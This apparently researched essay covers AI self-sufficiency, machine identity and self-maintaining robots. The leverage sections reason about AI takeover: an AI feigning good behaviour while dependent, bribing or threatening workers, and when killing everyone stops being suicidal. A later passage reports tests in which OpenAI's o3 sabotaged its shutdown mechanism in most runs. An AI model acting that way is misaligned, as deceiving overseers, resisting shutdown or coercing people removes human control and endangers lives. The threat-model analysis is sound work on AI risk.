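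Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 in 2025. Manufacturers shipped more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over 38,000 in the year so far, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). These counts are rough. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

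But most of the recent growth came from robots that greet visitors, guide them round theme parks or serve in shops. Counterpoint still classes manufacturing and warehouse work as proof-of-concept. Robots in service jobs like these don't help keep AI systems running, so the number of humanoids working in power stations, mines and chip factories would be a better measure of self-sufficiency than the total.

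Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the 100 million or more robots needed to replace human labour. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, reaching 100 million would take another decade, which fits Lee's estimate fairly well. If a few million robots were enough, as Cotra suggests, production would not delay self-sufficiency for long. Lee and Cotra need to settle how many robots an AI population requires before either can say much about dates.

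Finally, they disagree about knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on that knowledge beforehand, since automating those jobs would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI may become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

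Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make a chip factory much faster, so he is less sure it would be profitable. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, cannot expand quickly enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the bottleneck is knowledge that is hard to pass on. In that case, AI would be most valuable where it is hardest to train. Cotra's second reply matters more here because it doesn't depend on the experts' cooperation. It does depend on the AI having enough time, and an AI with a failing grid might not have decades for trial and error.

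Besides relying on robots, an AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks a very intelligent AI might develop these by directing laboratory research carried out by people and robots. The machines could bypass much of today's industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Their disagreement about this explains part of the gap between their forecasts, and we can't resolve it by counting robots.

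### How many people it takes

Among her weaker milestones, Cotra returns most often to the number of people an AI population still needs. She guesses that number is tens of millions today, and she wants researchers to track how it shrinks.

She thinks that an AI population might one day get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do odd physical jobs that the robots could not. Lee thinks thousands of people is far too few. Somebody has to climb the telephone poles and crawl under the floors to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be there to do it. He isn't sure whether the number of people needed is in the millions or hundreds of millions, but he thinks the jobs are too scattered for a few thousand to cover.

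Lee accepts that AI might be able to run a society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

The number of people an AI population would need is hard to define. Tens of millions of people may work in the industries that support AI now, but many of those jobs exist because AI serves a huge market, and a smaller AI population could do without them. The people it did need would also need food, housing and medicine, which other people or more robots would have to provide. Anyone estimating the number should therefore specify the size of the AI population, how long it has to last, and whether the count includes people such as farmers who support the workers.

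Even a rough estimate of how many human helpers an AI would need would be useful for judging danger. Cotra says it matters a lot whether the number is a million or a thousand. Nobody could secretly coerce a million people, but a few hundred could be held hostage, or could volunteer because they prefer the AI's side. Governments therefore have a reason to start worrying some time before the number reaches zero.

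### Whether the line is sharp

In principle, self-sufficiency is a threshold. The share of the kinds of parts it needs that a system can make for itself is called its closure ratio. An AI industry with a closure ratio of 99% would last only until its stock of the other 1% ran out. An industry that made every kind of part would not face this limit, as long as it made each kind as fast as it wore out.

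Even then, the population might shrink a long way before it settled. If a million chips each lasted six years and factories could make only 10,000 a year without people, the number of working chips would fall to about 60,000, at which point new chips would replace the ones that failed. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the smaller population could keep its factories going and grow again. Losing most of the original systems would not by itself count as failure, because the test applies to the population as a whole.

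In practice, nobody could tell when an AI population crossed the line. An industry with a 40-year stock of some special lubricant would run for 40 years just like one that could make the lubricant. Cotra adds in a later essay for Planned Obsolescence that when machines can first just barely keep an industry going, people will have no reason to hand it over to them, so nobody will find out that they can.

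That essay replaces the single threshold with three stages. Every major industry would now produce nothing if people stopped working in it, since even the best combine harvester needs a farmer. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce something without people, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would do better without people, as in chess. Adequacy in the production of AI is close to bare self-sufficiency.

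Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032, which fits her January forecast. The post's own median is late 2034 for a similar stage that also includes the ability to win wars. Its author calls these estimates unstable, and allows the AI a short period to repurpose factories and robots after people are gone. Without that period the date would presumably be later, so when AI reaches the threshold depends partly on how suddenly people disappear.

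Between adequacy and supremacy, an AI that killed everyone would survive, but its industry would produce less than before. An AI that wanted to grow would therefore have a reason to keep people working, though that reason would weaken gradually as the machines improved. An AI that expected people to shut it down might accept the lower output. Killing everyone thus stops being suicidal for an AI at a fairly definite point, but the danger to people begins earlier and keeps increasing afterwards.

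### Whether people would use their leverage

Yamakawa suggests that people could use their physical abilities as leverage while AI still needs them, and might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep that leverage. But he warns that an AI trying to survive might resist the delay, which could make the relationship between humans and AI more hostile.

People's leverage over an AI depends on what they can withhold. Cutting off electricity stops a data centre as soon as its backup supply runs out. Refusing to make new chips would take years to have the same effect, and an AI with plenty of spares might be barely affected at first. So although tens of millions of people may help keep AI running, only a few of them can stop it quickly.

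The rest of the people an AI needs would have to act together to restrain it, which is hard. A miner may not know that his quartz ends up in a chip, and if he walks out, the company can hire someone else. He would also lose his wages, while everyone would share the benefit of restraining a dangerous AI. An AI that controlled enough money could pay workers not to strike. A strike would be easier to organise if the AI depended on only a thousand workers, but the AI could also threaten or bribe them more easily than it could a larger workforce.

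Once hospitals, banks and power grids rely on AI, people would also harm themselves if they used their leverage and switched the AI off, so they would want good evidence that they had to. Some AI systems might deny them that evidence by behaving well for as long as they needed human help. Dependence would then keep the AI peaceful for a while, which is worth having, but people would lose their leverage at about the time they discovered they needed it. They would do better against an AI that misbehaved openly while it still needed their help.

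Companies are giving some of this leverage away, because each gains from automating its own factories and bears little of the shared risk. The British company Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the plants of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032, and Schaeffler has agreed to supply more than half of the actuators that move the joints of Humanoid's wheeled robots, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). The robots may therefore help the company that makes their own actuators. The deal is an ordinary one, and neither company has much reason to consider its effect on human bargaining power.

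Governments that wanted to keep some leverage over AI could require people to staff the power stations and substations that serve large data centres. This would probably cost much less than keeping people in every mine and factory, and it would protect the fastest means of control. But the staff would need the authority to cut the power and a way to know when to use it, and the rule would be ineffective if the AI could get electricity elsewhere.

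## What counts as survival for a machine

A robot can maintain itself only if there is a fact about what it has to preserve. Replacing its battery is plainly maintenance. But if it replaces every part, or moves its software to a new body and scraps the old one, it may have survived or it may have built a successor. A survival criterion is a rule that settles such cases by specifying what must continue for a given machine to count as still existing. A bacterium seems to need no such rule, because it falls apart when it stops rebuilding itself. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for artefacts, the things people make for a purpose, and these often give different results for the same repair.

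### The ship and its old planks

According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that somebody kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. The rebuilt ship also seems to be the original, so there would be two ships that are numerically the same, which Hobbes called absurd. Things are numerically the same if they are one thing, so two Roombas off the same production line are not numerically the same, even if they are exactly alike.

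The repaired ship has continuity of form, since a ship of that shape existed throughout and each repair changed it only slightly, while the reassembled ship has continuity of matter. Philosophers disagree about whether the puzzle has a solution (Rose, Machery and colleagues, *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, 2020). Theodore Scaltsas thinks conflicts between form and matter are so rare in daily life that our intuitions are too imprecise to resolve them. Brian Smart thinks the repaired ship is obviously the original and that our ordinary rules handle the case perfectly well.

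### Criteria for artefacts

The strictest criterion is sameness of matter, under which an artefact survives only while it keeps all its parts. A robot that replaced one of its own wheels would cease to exist, and a near-copy would take its place. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects this criterion as too strict to be useful, since only things that never changed could persist. A looser version would allow some new parts up to a limit, but it is hard to justify setting that limit at half rather than a third.

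If survival depends on continuity of form, a machine can replace every part and still survive, as long as it does so gradually. Ferrario reports that David Wiggins combined this criterion with function, requiring that an unbroken material path connect the earlier object to the later one and that both do the same job.

Function alone is not enough to make something the same artefact, because any working watch would then be the same watch as yours. Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas therefore also consider how an artefact's parts work together and how they are usually arranged. An aeroplane and a rocket could not be the same artefact, even though both fly.

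Ferrario adapts this idea to AI. On this theory, two AI systems are identical if they perform the same technical task and meet the same requirements, such as accuracy and safety, equally well. Two parcel-sorting robots that run different models in the same warehouse could therefore be identical. Ferrario imagines that the warehouse's managers would find this hard to accept. Their objection is reasonable, because they have two machines to charge and repair, and if one were destroyed, they would need some other criterion to explain which one it was. Ferrario's criterion is more useful to a buyer deciding whether one robot can replace another.

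Another approach relies on the purposes of makers and users. *Proper functionalism*, a philosophy thesis, holds that an artefact stays the same as long as people's practice of maintaining it sufficiently preserves its form. The practice unifies the artefact as a life unifies an organism. This handles Hobbes's case, because the Athenians were maintaining the ship in the harbour and nobody was maintaining the pile of planks. But if everyone died and a robot went on repairing itself, the human practice would end and the robot would apparently cease to exist, although nothing about it had changed. To avoid this, the theory would have to count the robot's own repairs as a maintaining practice.

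Finally, a machine might count as surviving as long as its program and stored data do. By this criterion, a machine can easily survive a change of body, but if someone copies it, it is unclear whether the copy is the same machine or a new one.

### Which boat people choose

Rose had earlier tested which of these criteria people use. He recruited 330 people online and gave each of them one of nine stories. In the basic version, a man builds a rowboat named Drifter and replaces every plank over thirty years, then uses the old planks to build a second boat to the same plans. One friend thinks the repaired boat is Drifter, and another thinks the reassembled one is. In other versions, a scientist gradually replaces the pieces of an organism or a rock. In some stories only the repaired object worked well, in some only the reassembled one did, and others didn't mention how well either worked.

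Ten people failed the comprehension questions, which left 320 answers. Higher scores meant more agreement with Andy. For the rowboat, the average was 2.79 when the repaired boat worked well, 3.75 when the story didn't mention function and 5.03 when the reassembled boat worked well. The pattern was similar for the rock (3.27, 4.16 and 5.75) and the organism. The kind of object made no significant difference, while function explained about 18% of the variation in the answers.

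In Rose's stories, handling the rock or the organism either cured the scientist's eczema or made it worse, so its function was its usefulness to him. Rose concludes that people see purposes throughout nature, and that philosophers should therefore dismiss people's intuitions about persistence. This is a fair reason to ignore what people think about rocks, but a weaker one for robots, since engineers do build them for a purpose. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would give the same weight to something a machine did only for its own benefit.

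Rose and his co-authors later presented the basic rowboat story to 2,722 people in 22 locations, in 17 languages. Participants had to side with Suzy or Andy and say how certain they were. Of the 2,426 who understood the story, 64% chose the repaired boat. The figure was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of the original planks. So did 63% of Bedouin participants in Israel, but with only 38 of them, the result could be chance. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more divided. Among the top scorers, 58% chose the repaired boat, compared with 76% of those who scored zero.

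Rose and colleagues infer that the ship is a real puzzle in every culture they studied, because a sizeable minority in each gave the less popular answer. This shows that people disagree, but it is weaker evidence that anybody feels torn, since both sides rated their certainty at about 79 out of 100 on average. The wording may also have favored Suzy's view, because she described the new planks as the result of "normal maintenance".

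Both studies suggest that our concept of the same object contains more than one rule, and that people weigh the rules differently. Neither can establish which boat is Drifter, and the cross-cultural study explicitly sets that question aside. If an engineer asked the public whether a self-repairing robot had survived, people would probably disagree, and the result might depend on how well the robot still worked.

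### Off, frozen or in pieces

A machine can also stop without losing any parts. Boden allows that a frozen spore isn't dead if it could metabolise again in suitable conditions. A switched-off robot seems to pass a similar test, because it keeps its structure and will run again when it has power.

A switched-off robot is not exactly like a spore. A spore needs only warmth and water to restart itself, using equipment that its parent cell helped to make. The robot may need somebody to press a button, although an engineer could easily add a solar panel that switched it on at sunrise. A dismantled robot needs somebody who knows how to put it together. Its parts could become a working robot, but so could a crate of new parts from the factory. Unlike these parts, the spore and the switched-off robot still have the organisation they need to restart. It therefore seems reasonable to call the switched-off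 robot dormant and to say that the dismantled one, if it exists at all, exists only in pieces.

Ferrario holds that a watch ceases to exist when it is dismantled, and that reassembling its gears produces a different watch, however short the interval. On this view, no watch would survive a cleaning that required taking it apart. Most owners would say that their watch still existed while it was in pieces, and both the same-matter criterion and the owner's purposes support that view.

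Maturana and Varela allow living systems no interruptions, so they would presumably have to say that a spore that had really stopped was dead, and that the thawed spore was a new organism in the same body. Boden is stricter about simulated creatures. She thinks that if they had been alive, they would have died when somebody unplugged the computer. Whether they would have died seems to depend on whether anybody saved them, because a saved program can resume where it stopped. But the saved creatures need a computer that they did nothing to build, whereas the spore carries most of what it needs to restart.

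### Weights, conversations and copies

With software, it is often unclear what is supposed to survive. A language model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training, and a company can run the same weights on thousands of chips in a vast number of separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of these would be the individual if language models had minds, and any of the same candidates could be the thing that survives.

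David Chalmers identifies the machine with the thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to another model halfway through. The weights last longest, since they outlive every conversation, but he objects that a model in this sense is abstract and need not be running anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between servers in several states while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

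Beckmann and Butlin think the running instance (one model's part in one conversation) is a stronger candidate than the thread. At every step, the model draws on stored results of its earlier processing as well as on the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) involves 64,000 links to earlier positions. Jonathan Birch had argued that too little connects one step to the next for anything to persist through a conversation.

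The individual that survives could also be a persona, a character that a model adopts. Suppose a user grows attached to a persona called Aura, loses the account, and then prompts the same model back into that character. If the persona is the individual, the user has recovered Aura, although she remembers nothing. If the running instance is the individual, the first Aura ended with her last conversation. The software agents in *OpenLife* are meant to contribute to their own continued existence, and no one can tell whether they have succeeded without first deciding what counts as the individual.

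The law may have to settle what counts as one AI agent before philosophers agree. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that penalties for AI agents will work only if they affect the agent whose goals led to the offence. They compare the problem to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's misbehaviour, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. They therefore propose counting each coherent set of goals as one agent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because a model might otherwise resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will not have the desired effect if the agent with the goals is a single conversation or a swarm of copies.

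They admit that counting agents by their goals doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. Their example starts as one version of Claude and gradually receives updated weights, new standing instructions and new conversations. They avoid the problem with a kind of company run by AI systems, which would remain the same legal entity even as those systems were replaced.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treat the language model as replaceable. One of their agents moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then changed from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from one chat service to another. Its identity record, memory and the labels of 22 past tasks were intact afterwards. In a later supervised test, all five agents that moved to another AI service and back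 completed a small arithmetic task at the first attempt. These results show that the records can survive a change of model, but Zhao and Zhao don't claim that an agent behaves the same way after the change.

Copying is a harder case, because two copies of an agent's folder on different servers have the same name and the same memories. Zhao and Zhao block the old copy from running before a move, and they count only the copy that the people in charge have authorised as the agent's continuation. They say they use "identity" only in a functional sense, and for that purpose the rule is a sensible way to stop two agents from both sending the same email. It would be an odd general account of survival, because somebody's decision would make only one of two identical copies the survivor.

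*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's identity separate from its memory and spreading that identity over several stores, because people's identities often survive the loss of some memories. Such an agent could lose one store and partly survive, so survival, if defined by information, would be a matter of degree. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) doubts that there is a definite answer to whether a copy of a model would still be the same individual after a little extra training. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of which of two copies of an agent is the original but offers no solution.

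### One robot and five verdicts

A hypothetical warehouse robot replaces every one of its parts over five years, one at a time, from a stock of spares. In the third year it replaces its processor and transfers its program and memory to the new one. At the end of the fifth year it copies its program and memory into a second body of the same design, and both robots keep working.

| Criterion | Every part replaced | Processor swapped | Copied once |
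|---|---|---|---|
| Same matter | Does not survive; on the strict version, it ends with the first new part | Does not survive on the strict version | The copy is a different robot |
| Continuous form | Survives, because the change is gradual | Survives, even if the new processor is blank | Only the robot in the old body is the original |
| Preserved function | Survives if it still moves boxes in the same way and as well | Survives on the same condition | Both robots qualify |
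| Makers' or users' purposes | Survives if the owner treats the new parts as upkeep | Survives on the same condition | The owner decides |
| Preserved information | Survives | Survives because the memory moved too | Both robots qualify |

The criteria conflict most when a robot is copied. Both robots meet the criteria of function and information, but they can't both be the original, because they would then be the same robot as each other, and one can be in Leeds while the other is in Lyon. Hobbes pointed out the same absurdity in the case of the rebuilt ship. One could add a tie-breaker, such as having the old body or the owner's authorisation, or follow Derek Parfit, who argued that when a person divides in two, what matters in survival can continue even though neither resulting person is identical to the original.

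Now suppose a falling shelf crushes the old body a minute after the copying. The copying was self-maintenance under the information criterion, but under the criterion of continuous form it was only reproduction, because the robot was destroyed and left a twin behind. Examining the robot more closely wouldn't tell us which description was right.

The processor raises a similar problem. If the robot had replaced its processor with a blank one during a routine repair, it would have survived by continuity of form, much as a person survives total amnesia, but not by the information criterion.

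### Individuals, types and populations

Part of the disagreement goes away if we specify whether an individual, a type, or a population is supposed to survive. An individual is one particular robot, a type is the design that many robots share, and a population is a group of robots whose membership may change.

A type of machine can survive even when no machine of that type is running. If every robot of a certain model were scrapped but the drawings remained, somebody could build more. The robot population would still have died out, just as an animal species is extinct once its last member dies, even if a laboratory has its genome on file. Stored weights are more like the drawings, so by preserving them Anthropic keeps a type available, whether or not any individual survives with it.

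Ferrario's criterion also works better for types than for individuals, since two robots that do the same job equally well can be of one type and still be two robots. Cotra's test of self-sufficiency is about populations, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a copied robot is the original. But machines that redesigned themselves over many generations might have nothing in common with the first ones except descent, and someone would have to decide whether the same population had survived.

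An action that helps a population of machines can harm an individual machine. A robot that gives its last good motor to another robot shortens its own life but may lengthen the life of the group. Whether this counts as self-maintenance depends on whether "self" means the robot or the group.

### Whose standard it is

Ferrario quotes the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who thought that whether an artefact stays the same one over time probably depends partly on its makers and users. If so, a self-repairing robot is really preserving whatever its owner cares about. An owner who wanted only clean floors could replace the robot overnight, and by that standard nothing would be lost. Rose's results fit this view, since the functions in his stories were all useful to somebody. Dalek, the program that rebuilt its own missing parts, was also working towards a target that Xie had set.

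*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) suggests a way to tell a machine's own standard from an imposed one. A thermostat's set temperature is stipulated. The thermostat can fail to keep a room at that temperature, but it has nothing at stake, because someone can change the setting and it will work just as well. Other conditions are constitutive, meaning the system must maintain them to keep operating.

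By Page's test, a self-charging robot has at least one constitutive condition, which is that its battery must not run flat. Its motors need current whatever purpose the owner chose for it. So the objection goes too far if it means that every fact about a robot's survival is up to its users.

A defender of the objection can ask what counts as operating. A robot vacuum with a jammed brush is broken as a cleaner but works as a vehicle, and Page's test gives no way to choose between these descriptions. One possible answer is to look at how the machine maintains itself. If a machine found its own faults and made its own spare parts, which a Roomba is far from doing, whatever kept that activity going would have to survive, and the brush would matter only if the activity needed it. The machine would then have a criterion for survival that nobody had chosen for it, much as a bacterium does.

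A machine might also think about what counts as its own survival and set its own criterion. Ward treats the ability to evaluate and change one's own aims as a requirement for being a person, and in January 2025 knew of no work that had tested AI systems for it. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by Leonard Dung and Christopher Register that how we count AI systems should reflect any concern the systems have for their own welfare.

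Some AI agents already write about this question. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that the Ship of Theseus comes up in 858 posts and comments collected from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent called S1nth wrote that the self is not its components but "the consistent execution of a function". This view suits anyone who wants the function performed. *Autoreflection* attributes the agents' reflective tone more to the harness, the software that people set up around the model, than to the text the model learned from. If that is right, S1nth's criterion may come from the people who set it up.

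Models' actions are probably better evidence than their posts. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the instructions added that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend their self-concern to copies, which would mean they act on something like the information criterion. But the models may have taken the extra sentence as a hint that shutdown was a bad outcome.

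Even a sincere choice might not make a criterion of survival correct. A woman who decides that she will live for as long as her diary does will still die, because her decision can't change the facts about her survival. But if Lowe is right, the facts about an artefact's survival depend partly on what makers and users decide. His wording covers "human or other intelligent artificers and utilizers", which could include a machine that makes its own parts and uses them for its own ends. The machine's owner might still judge it by another standard, for instance when deciding whether the warranty applied, but the machine's own standard would determine what it repaired.

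## Machines that feed, repair or pay for themselves

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes its own parts and uses them for its own ends. But for more than 75 years, engineers have been building machines that do some of their own upkeep. They started with machines that take in their own energy, which a machine can do without changing any of its parts.

### Going home to recharge

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. People called them tortoises because of their shells. Each had a light sensor and two valves that amplified the sensor's signal and controlled the motors. In the usual account, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* repeats, the robots moved around near a lighted hutch until their batteries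 ran low, then went in to recharge.

The tortoise had no battery gauge. When its battery was full, it turned away from very bright light. Walter reasoned that a low battery would weaken the amplifier, so the tortoise would no longer turn away from bright light and would continue into the hutch. The first of the two hutches caught fire, and people who have since restored or copied the tortoises disagree about how well the method worked.

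At best, a tortoise drove itself to the charger. People supplied the hutch's electricity and did a great deal of repair. Elmer and Elsie were unreliable and needed frequent attention. In 1951 Walter's technician, Bunny Warren, built six much better tortoises, but even their motors needed regular skilled maintenance, so researchers who built two replicas in 1995 fitted modern motors.

### Breaking even

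Going to a charger keeps a robot running only if it gains more energy there than it spends getting there. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, described the life of such a robot as a repeating cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla explains that they treated the robot's condition as a point that moves around as its supplies rise and fall, surrounded by limits it cannot cross and survive. If each cycle leaves the robot a little worse off than the last, it will eventually reach a limit. For energy, the condition for avoiding this is:

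energy gained refuelling ≥ energy spent working + energy spent finding fuel

Suppose a robot starts with 100 units of energy in its battery. In each cycle it uses 50 units working and 20 finding the charger, which delivers 70 units before it shuts off. The robot regains all the energy it used, so it can repeat the cycle for as long as its parts last.

Now suppose somebody moves the charger, so that finding it takes 25 units. The robot loses 5 units per cycle, so it starts its first six cycles with 100, 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 units. It now uses 75 units before it can recharge, so its battery goes flat just as it reaches the charger in the sixth cycle, even though it started that cycle three-quarters full. It could have kept going by doing 5 units less work per cycle.

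A robot must collect at least as much energy as it uses, and its battery must last from one refuelling to the next. A solar-powered robot might collect plenty of energy over a year and still run out in winter.

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, also account for time. Their simulated robot charges at 2 amperes, uses 2 amperes to drive and 4 to work, and takes 85 seconds to drive each way between its charger and its workplace. At a steady voltage, energy is proportional to current multiplied by time, so the round trip uses the energy gained in 170 seconds of charging. A robot that charged for less time than that could not do any work and get back. After half an hour on the charger, it can work for about 13 and a half minutes, which is 29% of the full cycle of charging, driving and working.

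Charging for longer lets a robot do more work per trip to the charger. But Wawerla and Vaughan find that a robot should sometimes leave before its battery is full, because its owner may want the work done soon. Pfeifer and Scheier make a related point in *Embodied Cognitive Science* with a robot that collects drinks cans. If it spends too long at the charger, the cans pile up faster than it can ever clear them. Pfeifer and Scheier call this an irrecoverable deficit, and by their definition such a robot isn't self-sufficient, even with a full battery.

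Wawerla and Vaughan also work out when the robot should stop working and go back to recharge. It should either leave when it has just enough energy to reach the charger, or stay, use that energy on the job and stop for good. The robot in this model keeps itself running only when that produces more value for its owner. In the example, staying would give it about 42 more seconds of work. If the value of work halves roughly every 40 minutes, a robot that keeps going back produces about 70% more value in total. In a rescue, where late help may be worth little, staying may be the better choice.

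A robot also needs some way to choose between working and refuelling. McFarland and Spier's robots multiplied how badly they needed something by how strongly their sensors detected it, and pursued whichever need scored higher. When no charger was in sight, the score for recharging was zero, so a robot with a nearly flat battery would not look for one. Spier solved this by always keeping the sensor reading slightly above zero, on the assumption that there was a charger somewhere.

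In Brussels in the 1990s, Luc Steels worked with McFarland on an arena where robots had to work for their electricity. A constant supply fed both a charging station and some boxes with lamps on top. When a robot bumped into a box, the box used less power for a while, which left more for the charging station. The robots increased their own energy supply this way, but the researchers provided the electricity and had decided that bumping into boxes would be useful work.

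### Robots that eat

*Energetically Autonomous Robots*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, distinguishes computational autonomy (deciding what to do) from energetic autonomy (keeping oneself supplied with energy over long periods). A robot that finds its own charger can have computational autonomy without energetic autonomy, because it still needs people to keep the charger supplied. The researchers wanted to build robots that could get their energy from food in their surroundings.

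Researchers in Bristol had already tried this with slugs. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that their 2000 prototype could find and catch slugs, but that its fuel system could never have produced enough energy to run it. The robot therefore failed the energy condition by a wide margin.

The group's next robots used microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons, producing an electric current. EcoBot-I ran on sugar and moved towards light. Its fuel cells needed added chemicals to carry the electrons, and somebody had to replace these chemicals because they degraded after three or four weeks.

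EcoBot-II could run on unprocessed food. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, put one dead fly in each of its eight fuel cells. The robot stored electricity until it had enough to move about 2 cm towards a light, measure the temperature and transmit the result by radio. It then repeated the cycle.

The robot ran for up to 12 days. Melhuish and colleagues say that it repeated its routine about every 14 minutes, but judging by their totals, it seems to have been much slower on the long runs. It made 150 moves in 264 hours, an average of one every hour and three-quarters, and covered about 2 metres. The eight flies contained about 700 joules of energy, of which the robot converted 9.5 joules, a little over 1%, into work.

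EcoBot-II was an advance because it turned its food into electricity without a battery or mains supply, but people did nearly everything else. They put the flies in, moistened the electrodes with artificial seawater, topped up the cells with rainwater and collected the bacteria from a sewage works. The robot could not catch food or get rid of its waste. It also never completed McFarland and Spier's cycle, since it ran on a single meal that somebody had given it.

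The bacteria are the only part of EcoBot-II with a metabolism in Boden's strongest sense, because they build and maintain their own bodies. Melhuish and colleagues describe the arrangement as a symbiosis, in which the robot houses the microbes and takes electricity from them. Living parts have an advantage for upkeep because they can replace themselves. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman mention an earlier fuel cell whose bacteria produced continuous power for five years. But the bacteria don't renew the robot's motors, wheels or electrodes, so the robot as a whole doesn't produce itself.

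EcoBot-III did more of its own feeding. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) designed it to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. It ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure forced people to step in.

The robot that could do more for itself lasted for less time. One comparison between two prototypes doesn't prove much, but a plausible explanation is that a robot that collects food and expels waste needs extra machinery, which can break. Automating one kind of upkeep can therefore add to another. Even with an unlimited supply of flies, the robot would still need someone to repair it.

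### Limping, swapping and making

A robot with a broken leg might learn to limp, fit a spare leg or make a new one. People sometimes call all three self-repair, although limping leaves the leg broken and fitting a spare still requires somebody to make it.

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that built models of its own body. It started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of its shape that would explain the result. Then it tried another movement for which the models predicted different results, and kept the most accurate models. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and used it to learn to limp.

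Antoine Cully and colleagues made this kind of recovery much faster in 2015. While their six-legged robot was still intact, they used a simulation to find thousands of ways for it to walk. After they damaged a leg, the robot tried a promising gait and measured how well it worked. If the result was poor, the robot lowered its performance estimates for similar gaits and tried a different one. It usually found a working gait within two minutes.

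These robots compensated for damage without repairing it. That can be very useful, especially if it gets the robot to a charger or a workshop, but the robot has fewer working parts each time it is damaged. A six-legged robot may manage on five legs and perhaps on four, but no gait will help once it has lost too many.

Replacing parts avoids this problem as long as there are spares. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its humanoid robot Walker S2 changing its own battery in about three minutes. The robot carries two batteries, so it can run on one while it replaces the other with a charged one from a rack. But UBTech designed the battery to come out easily, and people still supply the rack, the electricity and the batteries.

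Most other parts would be harder to change. A robot that needs both arms to replace an elbow motor can't do the job when one of its elbows has failed, but another robot could. In *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots*, Shi (2021) proposes teams of robots that diagnose faults and replace one another's modules as well as their own. The theory is meant for places such as nuclear disposal sites, where the robots become contaminated and bringing them out for maintenance is undesirable.

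Shi also considers how to choose a team's spares. If a robot has ten essential modules, each with a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chance that all ten last is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the team has one equally reliable spare for every module, the robot's chance of getting through the year rises to at least 90%, assuming that every replacement succeeds. But the team will eventually run out of spares and need somebody to deliver more.

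"Robot metabolism", which Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues published in July 2025, comes closest to the biological idea of taking in matter. Their robots consist of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at the ends. The bars can crawl, join up into flat shapes and then fold into three-dimensional ones. A pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made the robot about two-thirds faster downhill. These robots can take bars from their surroundings or from other robots, and shed bars that stop working.

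The new bar becomes part of the robot's body, unlike a battery from a charging rack. But each bar is already a complete machine, built by people, with its own motors and battery. An animal breaks down its food and makes new tissue from the pieces, whereas adding a bar is closer to receiving an organ transplant, or to ordering a finished leg, as Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot does.

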